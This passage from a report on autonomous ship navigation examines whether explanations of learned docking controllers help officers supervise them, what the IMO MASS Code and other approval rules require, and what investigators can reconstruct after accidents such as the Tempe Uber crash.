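Errors were also far more common in all these experiments than they should be at sea. In the ship game, an eighth to a quarter of the aid's recommendations to turn were wrong. If a docking network failed once in 10,000 dockings, an officer who watched 20 a day would see about one failure every 500 days. According to the review, supervisors become less likely to notice a problem and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable. Real officers may therefore miss a larger share of faults than the students did.

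### What trust ratings can and cannot show

In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (2025), Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues studied how trust changes during an encounter. They asked 26 seafarers to watch a simulated 225-metre bulk carrier meet a container ship coming from its right. Participants thought the carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was steering it according to a script. In three versions, the carrier turned right, as the collision rules favour, either early, at the usual time or at the last moment. In the fourth, it turned left at the usual time. After each run, participants rated their trust at five stages of the encounter, from 1 to 7.

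Trust fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, then partly recovered. The changes were small. Average ratings for the five stages ranged from 3.62 to 3.94, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5. Participants trusted the ship significantly more when it turned right at the usual time than when it turned left, which went against the rules. This suggests some calibration. But Song and colleagues found no significant difference between the four versions in how trust changed over the encounter. Participants may have become uneasy whenever the ship manoeuvred, even correctly.

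The participants only watched, and no run ended in a collision, so nobody knows whether those who reported less trust would have taken over. The ship game gives a rough idea of how closely reported trust and behaviour are linked. Students who reported more trust followed the aid's advice more often, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.67. Squared, these mean that differences in trust account for about 20 to 45% of the differences in behaviour. A trust questionnaire is therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do, and an explanation that earns seafarers' trust may not improve their supervision.

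### Reasons for a manoeuvre

The ship displays described so far mostly show what a system has detected, what it rates as risky and which route it has planned. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* comes closer to explaining why a system selects one action over another. Jose, Madsen and colleagues used a conventional planner that gives each possible manoeuvre seven penalties, for things like collision risk, breaking the rules and leaving the planned route, and selects the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

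To explain the choice, the program compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative and reports the penalty that favours the chosen one most. Suppose a starboard turn gets 5 penalty points for collision risk, 0 for rule-breaking and 20 for leaving the route, a total of 25. A port turn gets 15, 30 and 5, a total of 50. The starboard turn's biggest advantage is 30 points on rule-breaking, so the display cites the relevant rule.

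The display leaves out that the port turn stays closer to the route, because the method considers only the costs on which the planner's choice is better. This keeps the explanation short, but it gives the officer only arguments for accepting the manoeuvre. An officer looking for a reason to intervene might learn more from the strongest argument against it.

Four experienced officers used the display in four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept each proposed manoeuvre. They generally found the explanations useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that the information was enough for their decision. Their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer hardly looked at the explanations in the first encounter because the planned track was clear enough, while another thought the explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were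 involved.

All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single ship. In one of the encounters with two ships, three declined the proposal because they wanted to communicate with the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that departs from the rules. The fourth accepted it and credited the comparison with the alternative for that decision. The study doesn't establish who was right, so it can't show whether the explanation improved the decision. It also had no group without explanations, and the officers could pause and rewind the video.

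Another advantage of this planner over the docking network is that its explanation gives the costs it actually used to choose, so the explanation is true, even if incomplete. Attributions from a model tree are not guaranteed to be true, and experiments with accurate displays do not test how officers would respond to explanations that are sometimes false.

The results do apply to some parts of a docking display. With any kind of controller, the officer could see the measured distance to the quay, nearby boats and the state of the sensors. A planned track would be harder to provide, because the docking network does not calculate one. There is much less evidence for displaying the percentages that Gjærum and colleagues proposed. These show how much speed or heading influenced a command, but not whether the command is safe.

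### How many seconds the officer has

In open water, an officer usually has time to read an explanation. The radar display designed by van de Merwe and colleagues draws the ship's track in three six-minute steps, so the officer can see a manoeuvre well in advance.

Near the quay, the available time depends on the stopping distance. The time left to decide is

(distance to the quay − stopping distance) / speed

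The ship in the earlier runtime-guard example needs 15 metres to stop from 1 metre a second. If the network starts to misbehave 20 metres from the quay, the officer has (20 − 15) / 1 = 5 seconds to notice the problem, judge it and take over.

The students in the ship game had eight seconds to make a simple choice of turns, with one other ship to consider. An officer who needed the same time when docking would have to start deciding at least 23 metres from the quay. A docking decision may well take longer, since an explanation can involve several inputs and five thruster commands, and reading a 20-word sentence takes about five seconds at normal speed.

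A speed limit is a far more dependable way to gain time than a display that is quicker to read. At half a metre a second, the same ship can stop in 5 metres, so an officer 20 metres from the quay has 30 seconds to react instead of five.

The screen could also count down the seconds until a takeover would come too late. This calculation requires the ship's position, speed and stopping ability, but no explanation of the network. A computer that can do it can also trigger the takeover itself, as a runtime guard does, without the risk of distraction. A person is therefore a poor main safeguard in the last few metres, with or without explanations. The officer can contribute more before the approach begins, by deciding whether the day's wind and traffic are within the limits the network has been tested for. The officer has minutes to make that decision, and an explanation of where the network tends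 to fail could help.

### An experiment with real faults

None of these studies combines a learned controller that really fails, an explanation produced from that controller, and a supervisor who can prevent the accident. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset wrote in *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* that whether explanation techniques are useful in real ship operation was an open question, and the later experiments have not answered it.

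Researchers could test whether explanations help people supervise in a bridge simulator, with licensed officers and several trained docking networks. Some of the networks should have faults that training actually produces, such as overshooting because the training simulator left out a thruster delay. One group of officers would have the usual instruments. A second would also see the ship's stopping margin, and a third would see feature attributions as well. A fourth would see attributions that look just as convincing but come from a different docking. If the third and fourth groups did equally well, any benefit from the explanations would not come from their content.

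The main outcome should be the share of faulty dockings in which the officer takes over early enough to prevent a hard collision. The researchers would also need to count needless takeovers, since an officer who always takes over would catch every fault. Ratings of trust and usefulness could help interpret the results but could not replace them.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% of faults caught, it would need about 93 faulty dockings in each group. If each officer met three faults, that would mean at least 31 officers per group, or 124 across the four groups. If one docking in 20 were faulty, each officer would have to supervise 60 dockings. A realistic failure rate would be lower still and would require an impractical number of dockings. A smaller first experiment could compare only the real and the mismatched attributions.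 If officers caught no more faults with the real ones, there would be little reason to display attributions on the bridge.

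## What approval rules ask for

A maritime authority has to decide under existing rules whether the docking network may berth a real ship, before researchers have settled whether explanations help officers. The newest rules for ships are in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code in May 2026, and governments have been able to apply it since 1 July.

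The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, when the flag state's maritime authority finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It would not cover the experimental ferry in Trondheim, which carries passengers. The Code applies to each autonomous function separately, so it could cover a fully crewed cargo ship that used the docking network only to berth.

The general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The Code gives no failure rate for this, so the applicant and the authority have to agree on criteria.

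### What the officer must be able to do

Under paragraph 8.7, crew and remote operators who manage an autonomous function should be able to understand and interpret its outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and override it if required. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control.

The docking network outputs five thruster commands. An officer can interpret these in a practical sense, for instance by seeing that the thrusters are pushing the stern towards the quay, without knowing why the network chose them. Verifying a decision is harder because the officer needs something to compare it with. Either a speed limit for each distance from the quay or a display of the ship's stopping margin would work.

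Under paragraph 10.7, the software should give operators accurate and unambiguous information about the situation and let them check its performance at any time through "timely indicators of task status". Such indicators show how the docking is going, but not why the system issued a command. A designer can provide this operator transparency for a network that nobody understands. Under paragraph 16.5, the override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides.

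Paragraph 9.13, a single sentence, provides for transparency in the design of operations and decision-making processes. It doesn't specify who should be able to see what.

For a docking ship, the most demanding of these provisions is that operators should always have time to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". The officer in the earlier example had five seconds to act near the quay, which would be hard to call ample, however good the display. A lower approach speed would give the officer more time. A runtime guard could also step in, but paragraph 8.7 is about what people can do, so an applicant could not meet it with a guard alone.

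### Two readings of "explainable"

Paragraph 10.4 is the most likely to cause disputes about neural networks. According to its first sentence, software should be "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", and this extends to "all decision-making processes". On a broad reading, someone has to be able to explain every decision. The docking network issues up to 2,500 sets of thruster commands in a run, and each would need an explanation.

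Under the second sentence, transparency and explainability should give relevant personnel "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with the help of auditable methods, data sources and design documents. On a narrow reading, "explainable" means only this. The developers would document the network's reward function, its training stages and what the simulator left out. The officers would learn how the network works and where it tends to fail. Nobody would have to explain why the network commanded 30 kilonewtons of bow thrust at a particular moment.

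The word "all" favours the broad reading, as does the use of "explainable" alongside "transparent", since good documentation alone might make software transparent. But the first sentence refers to decision-making processes rather than decisions, and an engineer can explain a process by describing how the network was trained and what information it receives. The chapter also allows authorities to apply its principles through software quality standards, which mostly govern how companies develop, test and document their software.

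The Code's general aims give only limited guidance on whether to require explainability. One aim is to avoid unintended barriers to new technology, and a strict explainability rule could exclude neural networks that serve as electronic lookouts as well as those that steer. Another is to be technology neutral, which would rule out a ban on neural networks as such but allow a rule that every decision must be explainable, even if some technologies cannot meet it.

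IMO defined 44 terms in the Code, but not "explainable". SOLAS, whose definitions apply to terms the Code leaves undefined, doesn't define it either. The narrow reading seems more natural, because it would be odd to ask for knowledge of "development processes" if the drafters had single commands in mind. But each flag state decides for itself, so two could reach different decisions about the same network.

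The broad reading might also achieve little. An applicant could comply by storing the York method's exact formulas for every step, although no officer could use them. A model tree's explanations are shorter but may be wrong about the network. An authority that wanted an explanation of every command would therefore also have to specify who must be able to understand it and how the applicant should show that it describes the network accurately.

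A ship that seeks a certificate must meet paragraph 10.4, even though the paragraph, like the rest of the Code, uses the word "should". IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* describes the provisions in the Code's first two parts, which include this paragraph, as prescriptive. Authorities may waive chapters in the third part, which covers functions such as navigation, but the principles in the second part always apply. A flag state that has chosen to use the Code could refuse a ship a certificate because nobody can explain its software.

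### From design to operation

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap. The last column applies them to the docking ship.

| Step | Main content | For the docking ship |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | A "concept of operations" that describes the ship and its use; a first risk assessment | Which harbours, which berths and who supervises |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment; division of tasks between people and software; deviations from existing rules; test plan | Hard contact with the quay as a main hazard; a plan to test sensor faults and thruster delays |
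| Testing | Simulation, tests of single systems and full-scale trials | Simulated dockings, then real ones |
| Final approval | Evidence that the ship meets the agreed criteria; a survey of the ship | The case that it berths as safely as a conventional ship |
| Operation | Regular surveys; a new assessment of whatever changes | A review when the developers retrain the network |

Most of this is ordinary safety engineering. The test plan should cover unexpected inputs, including those with unexpected order or timing, and the system's response to faults. Simulation may provide part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale testing. The docking network has only steered a simulated ship, so it could get no further than the third step on its present record.

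A developer needs real dockings as evidence but can't carry them out without permission. Provisional certificates are meant to solve this problem. An authority can issue one before the full-scale trials if the individual systems have passed their tests and the authority has accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the trials to a set period and area. The ship should also have extra protection during the trials, for example by operating in a different mode from the one planned for normal service. For the docking ship, this could mean having a pilot on the bridge who is ready to override the controller.

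Such a trial would reveal common faults but could not establish a very low failure rate. By the earlier arithmetic, six months at 20 dockings a day without a failure would show only that the rate is below about one in 1,200 dockings.

If the software changes after approval, the company should re-evaluate its concept of operations. If the change alters that concept, the company should also repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. An update that could affect the software's stability may lead to an additional survey. The authority may decide how much work is needed. If the developers retrained the docking network, they would find it hard to argue that the change affected only a small part of the assessment.

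### Operating limits and fallback states

IMO distinguishes between the operational design domain (ODD) of a single system or function and the operational envelope of the whole ship. The ODD covers conditions such as the maximum wind speed and wave height, as well as foreseeable equipment faults. The operational envelope describes what the ship can do safely, including with people in control.

Suppose tests support using the docking network in winds of up to 5 metres a second, and a pilot can berth the ship in winds of up to 12. At 8 metres a second, the network is outside its ODD but the ship is still inside its envelope. The Code calls this a degraded state, and the pilot can berth the ship. At 15 metres a second, the ship is outside its envelope and should enter a fallback state planned in advance, such as waiting outside the harbour. If it cannot stay within any fallback state, a contingency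 plan applies.

An autonomous system and its related equipment should be able to detect whether the system is within its ODD. The docking network could not do this alone, because none of its nine inputs measures wind or current. The ship would need a wind sensor, a way to estimate the current and a separate program to compare both with the limits. The limits would be very tight at first, since the network trained in a harbour with no outside forces.

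Fallback states should not create an intolerable risk, and depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent state should be available at any time. Simply stopping the thrusters near the quay would not qualify. The Code also provides for anchors that a remote operator or the ship itself can release, but an anchor needs room to take hold, so the ship would still need a capable backup controller for the last few metres.

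An authority can test these provisions much more directly than it can test paragraph 10.4. It can simulate a rising wind or disconnect a sensor, then check whether the ship detects the problem and reaches its fallback state. In practice, much of the Code is therefore closest to relying on tests and runtime guards. It also requires explanations, though how much it requires is uncertain.

### When the Code may become binding

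According to IMO (2026), work on a mandatory version will begin in 2028, with adoption planned by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations at the May meeting thought this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036, and IMO recorded that the working group also considered 2032 ambitious.

Before then, governments will report on their experience with the voluntary Code. The working group ran out of time to draft a framework for these reports and left it to the Maritime Safety Committee's next meeting. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so there was no decision at the start of that month. The committee also has to design a form for the reports. If each authority had to state on the form what it had accepted as "explainable", the drafters of the mandatory version would have cases to work from. Otherwise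 the same ambiguous sentence could become binding.

### What classification societies have approved

Flag states can let classification societies issue the certificates, and these societies also have their own rules. In November 2026, DNV, one of these societies, gave an approval in principle to AUTONOMAST, a kit from the Singapore company ST Engineering that converts crewed vessels into unmanned ones. ST Engineering calls this a world first under DNV's rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships (Ozberk, 2026, *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*).

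The assessment covered remote supervision, cooperation between operators and the system, fallback behaviour and fault handling. The MASS Code covers much the same topics. DNV found no significant technical barrier to building the design, but that falls far short of approving it for every vessel and task. An approval in principle is closer to the second of the Code's five steps than to the fourth.

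AUTONOMAST is the approved system most similar to the docking network, because it includes an autonomous berthing function. But Ozberk does not say whether any part of its control is learned. A conventional program could do the berthing, as one did on the Trondheim ferry. The approval therefore isn't evidence that a classification society has accepted a neural network as a ship's controller.

MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes another project, a study by the American classification society ABS, two South Korean companies that build and operate ships, and the navigation software company Avikus. They want to leave the bridge of a very large ore carrier empty in low-risk conditions away from harbour, such as on the open ocean. They will use data from real crews, including response times, to help define when someone has to be on the bridge.

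This study is not an approval, but it suggests that the industry expects to get approval first for the open ocean, where a person called to the bridge may have many minutes to understand the situation. Docking leaves little time, and a learned docking controller would have to meet its hardest requirements from the first day.

### What stands in the way of approval

Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022), most of them at SINTEF, examined the problem from the applicant's side in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*. Approval normally guarantees how equipment will behave. Developers can measure a learned model's performance in situations like those in its training data, but they cannot guarantee it in every situation a ship may meet. The researchers also considered it unrealistic to certify a system that keeps learning at sea, because it would eventually no longer be the system the authority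 approved. The docking network avoids this second problem as long as its weights stay fixed after training.

They recommended using AI mainly to detect and classify objects, under restricted conditions, and handing over to a person when the risk or the model's uncertainty is high. Approval would then depend less on the model being right in every situation and more on its ability to signal when it might be wrong.

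One way to estimate a network's uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times on the same input and randomly leaves out some of its weights each time. If 50 runs on one harbour state all gave a bow thrust between 28 and 32 kilonewtons, the estimated uncertainty would be low. If the results ranged from −10 to 40 kilonewtons, the system would call the operator.

This makes the uncertainty estimate critical to safety, so the authority would have to test it as strictly as the controller. Close agreement between the runs doesn't show that the command is right. For example, when a slow microcontroller made the waste-collecting catamaran overshoot, the network's inputs may well have looked normal, and an alarm based on that estimate might not have gone off.

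Murray and colleagues expected explanations to make approval easier, mainly by helping operators judge when to trust a model. They also warned that explanations could make matters worse if they gave operators more information they did not understand.

In *VerifAI*, a study for the German maritime agency BSH, Koch, Stach and colleagues reasoned that manufacturers want to know how a model reaches its decisions, while regulators should ask whether the decisions are accurate. They therefore proposed an audit that leaves out explanations and works for any type of model. It splits a system into parts and verifies each one separately.

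The audit would suit the conventional docking system, which has separate parts, but an auditor could only test the docking network as a whole. According to the same study, a network with fixed weights can still perform worse over time because its surroundings change. For instance, growth on a ship's hull increases drag, so good results at the first audit would not be enough for the life of the ship.

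The distinction between "how" and "whether" works well as long as the tests represent the conditions of use, but less well when they may have missed something. The wildfire tree, for example, never sent its drones south or east. Reading the controller revealed that fault, which no test in the original simulator could have shown an auditor. An agency that left explanations out entirely would also struggle to apply paragraph 10.4, even on the narrow reading.

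Another obstacle was administrative. Before a manufacturer can sell marine equipment in the European Union, an accredited body has to check it against the standards listed for that type of equipment. Koch and colleagues found that the 2021 list, then in force, had no category for AI systems and no procedure for verifying them. Even a manufacturer with a safe and fully explained controller would have had no standard to certify it against.

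### Aircraft and drones

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability more precisely than IMO. Its 2024 guidance defines it as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how a machine learning application produces its results. The guidance separates what developers, certifiers and investigators need from what the crew need during operation.

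The same separation would remove much of the doubt about paragraph 10.4. Developers and approvers could take weeks to study what determines the docking network's commands, while the officer might need only the stopping margin and a warning.

However, the guidance is of limited use for a controller like this one. EASA wrote it for applications that assist people or work with them under supervision, and for models trained on collected data rather than by reinforcement learning. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, a step from guidance towards formal rules.

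Drones can be approved differently because European rules sort their flights by risk. In the middle category, the operator assesses what the drone could hit on the ground and in the air, and the authority sets conditions to match. A drone with a learned motor controller could in principle get permission to fly over an empty field if a separate system reliably stopped it from leaving the area. Nobody would need to explain its motor commands, since even a crash would be unlikely to hurt anyone. A cargo ship in a harbour cannot be kept away from people and other vessels in the same way.

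### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements directly to AI in machinery, a category that includes many industrial robots. For marine equipment and civil aviation, including certain drones, the Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a robot manufacturer would need to check how the current version treats machinery and when the manufacturer's duties begin.

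The requirements resemble paragraph 8.7 of the MASS Code more than the broad reading of 10.4. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output, which the MASS Code's oversight provisions do not mention.

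If the rules on marine equipment applied these requirements to the docking network, its manufacturer would have to provide instructions that state the network's limits, a display that the officer can interpret and a working override. An explanation of each thruster command might help the manufacturer meet these requirements but would not clearly be necessary. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as whether to grant them a loan, but a port authority could not use this right to find out why a ship had hit the quay.

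## What investigators can reconstruct after an accident

To find out why the ship hit the quay, the port authority would need accident investigators, who depend on what the ship recorded. If good records alone can show why a learned controller failed, people can learn from its accidents without understanding how the network works internally. Otherwise, the fault may remain on every ship that runs the same network.

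### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's data and a playback of the sensor recordings from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline based on them.

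The car's perception software combined data from lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras, and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Prediction software then assigned many objects a goal based on their label, such as driving along their lane, and used the goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. If that path crossed the car's own, planning software changed the car's speed or course.

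The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the same crash describes a weakness in the second step. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and usually treated it as stationary. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and always treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
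| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

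The system never predicted that she would walk across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. In such an emergency, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and then to slow down only gradually if the permitted braking could not prevent the crash. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

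The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and phone records showed a video streaming throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Investigators could have reached all these findings even if the car had been driven by a neural network that nobody could interpret.

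### What separate modules made visible

The findings about the software did depend on its design. One part of the program had to pass labels and predicted paths to the next, so Uber could record them as separate items. The rule about earlier positions was also explicit, so engineers could see what was wrong with it and change it.

The labels were harder to explain. The timeline shows that "vehicle" became "other", but not what in the lidar data caused the change. The NTSB did not need to find out, because it expected a system under development to mislabel objects and held that Uber should have had safeguards for such errors.

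If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, the same kind of log would contain the video, the car's speed and the network's commands. Investigators would see that the car did not brake hard, but the log would not show whether the network had failed to detect the woman, had detected her but misjudged her path, or had registered the danger without braking. Each fault would need a different repair.

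Investigators could look for a signal inside the network that corresponds to a person on the road. But finding one would not show that the network used it. Grant and colleagues found that a robot model can contain information about an instruction and still not act on it.

The woman became visible in the real car's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's braking tests, that was about the last moment when full braking could have stopped the car before it reached her. Investigators could conclude from the video that a network relying on that camera had almost no time to spare, even if they knew nothing about its weights.

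### Accidents with uncrewed boats

Published accounts of four recent accidents with uncrewed boats contain no evidence that a neural network caused any of them. Two happened during US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025. Reuters reported in August that one autonomous boat had stalled during a July test and that, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side and vaulted over the deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the first boat adrift and the second approaching at high speed. Viewers cannot tell from the footage whether the second boat failed to detect the first or detected it and did not respond.

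In the other accident, on 23 June, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and Reuters did not report how much each factor contributed to each accident.

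More is known about the June accident. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy first said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the boat's engine, but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. A safety investigation later found that an operator on the dock had accidentally released the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode, according to an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the boat towing it.

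That rule probably explains why the boat sped away, but Manson writes that it remains unclear why the boat then turned back towards the overturned vessel. The Navy's remedies included a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of which mode a boat is in, but did not involve explaining the software.

By contrast, a machine-written entry in a public incident database, the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), attributes both accidents to "AI-related malfunctions". For the June accident, that label leaves out the operator's mistake. A company that relied on it might retrain a network instead of installing the button that was needed.

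The third accident happened on Lake Erie in August 2024, when a motorboat hit a 4.8-metre uncrewed research vessel. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports the NTSB's findings that only about 30 centimetres of the hull showed above the water and that the pilot ashore was monitoring the vessel too passively. The article also reports that the software returned the vessel to set points when it drifted more than 150 feet (about 46 metres) away, but that the vessel could not avoid traffic. Investigators therefore had no avoidance decision to explain.

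In the fourth, in September 2025, a crew transfer vessel collided with the uncrewed survey vessel X18 in a wind farm off England. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch had finished investigating by September 2026, but its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives no cause. A log kept only on board can be lost with the vessel, so operators should also send the important data ashore during the voyage.

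### What the ship should record

Paragraph 9.10 of the MASS Code covers this risk. Data stored on board should be protected during an incident and retrievable afterwards. Logs should be kept for at least 30 days and given to investigators on request. They should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operations and "automated decision-making processes". The existing rules on voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply.

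Recording the docking network's inputs and commands would take very little storage. With nine inputs and five commands per step, at four bytes each, a run of 2,500 steps would take 140 kilobytes. At 20 dockings a day, 30 days of runs would take 84 megabytes, and a copy of the network would add less than one megabyte. Recording camera images would take far more space.

Paragraph 9.10 does not mention keeping a copy of the network, but investigators would need the exact version that was steering. With its weights and the recorded inputs, they can recalculate the value of every unit at every step. In that sense the record of the decision is complete, although it contains no reason a person could read.

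The log should also include what the thrusters actually did. Batista and colleagues needed an oscilloscope to discover that a microcontroller was delaying their catamaran's thrusters. A log of commanded and measured thrust would have shown the delay directly.

The minimum retention period of 30 days is long enough to secure the data after a collision, but short for finding a rare fault. Investigators might want to know whether the network had nearly hit the quay in similar conditions before, and at 20 dockings a day, 30 days of data covers only the last 600 dockings.

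The engineering association IEEE has a more detailed scheme in its transparency standard, IEEE 7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which sets out five levels for accident investigators. In the version for robots, each level adds to the one before:

1. A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident, which investigators can play back.
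2. A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, users' commands and outputs to the motors.
3. The same log in an established format, together with the robot's high-level decisions.
4. The reasons for those decisions.
5. Tools that help investigators visualise the log.

Under the draft, the level can vary by robot. In a worked example, the drafters considered level 3 enough for a hospital vacuum cleaner, partly because it would not learn.

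Uber's log contained much of what level 4 requires, since it recorded the car's plans along with the labels and predicted paths behind them. The docking network could easily reach level 2, but its only decisions are thruster commands, and it produces no reasons for them that could be logged. Its developers could store SHAP scores or a model tree's percentages as "reasons", but these might be wrong. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters disagreed over a similar problem, with some worrying that system-generated explanations could introduce errors into the record.

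It seems better to log the raw data and generate explanations only after an accident. Investigators have weeks rather than seconds, so they can compare several methods and use the York method to calculate the exact formula behind any command. Logging explanations at the time makes sense mainly if the officer saw them, because they may have influenced what the officer did.

### Replaying an accident with changed inputs

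Investigators can also replay the accident if they have a saved copy of the network. They give it the recorded inputs and check that it produces the recorded commands, then change one input and see how the commands change. If the network has a memory, they need its contents at the start of the replay, and if it chooses commands partly at random, they need the random numbers it used.

Suppose the docking ship hits the quay, and the log shows the network was still commanding forward thrust when its sensors put the berth 9 metres away. A camera on the quay shows the true distance was 6 metres. The investigators replay that moment with the berth distance set to 6 metres and the distance to the nearest obstacle corrected to match. If the network now commands reverse thrust, the sensor error changed the command. If it still commands forward thrust, accurate sensors would not have corrected the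 command, and the investigators have found a fault in the policy.

When investigators replay an accident, they might find several changes that would each have made the network command reverse thrust, such as the ship moving 0.2 metres a second slower. They cannot tell from the replay alone which change to call the cause. They also need to know what each part was supposed to do, for example that the sensor should have been accurate to within half a metre.

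Investigators need a simulator to find out whether a different command would have stopped the ship in time. That command would have moved the ship to a different position, so the inputs recorded afterwards would no longer apply. The answer depends on how well the simulator represents the wind, the thrusters and the hull.

As part of the Tempe investigation, Volvo ran simulations of this kind to test how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

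Uber replayed the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Uber had changed several things since the crash, including how the system used earlier positions and how it braked in emergencies. The replay is therefore evidence for the new version as a whole but does not show which change prevented the collision.

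It also cannot show whether the new version is safe in other situations. Uber had delayed hard braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, and the crash had happened at about 40.

The problem is greater for a retrained network, because training that corrects one command may change others anywhere in the harbour. If the retrained docking network passes a replay of the accident, that is one successful trial, which by the earlier arithmetic only puts the failure rate below 95%. Investigators can run thousands of trials by varying the wind, the speed and the sensor error, but these all test situations close to the original accident, so the developers would still have to repeat the tests for the rest of the harbour.
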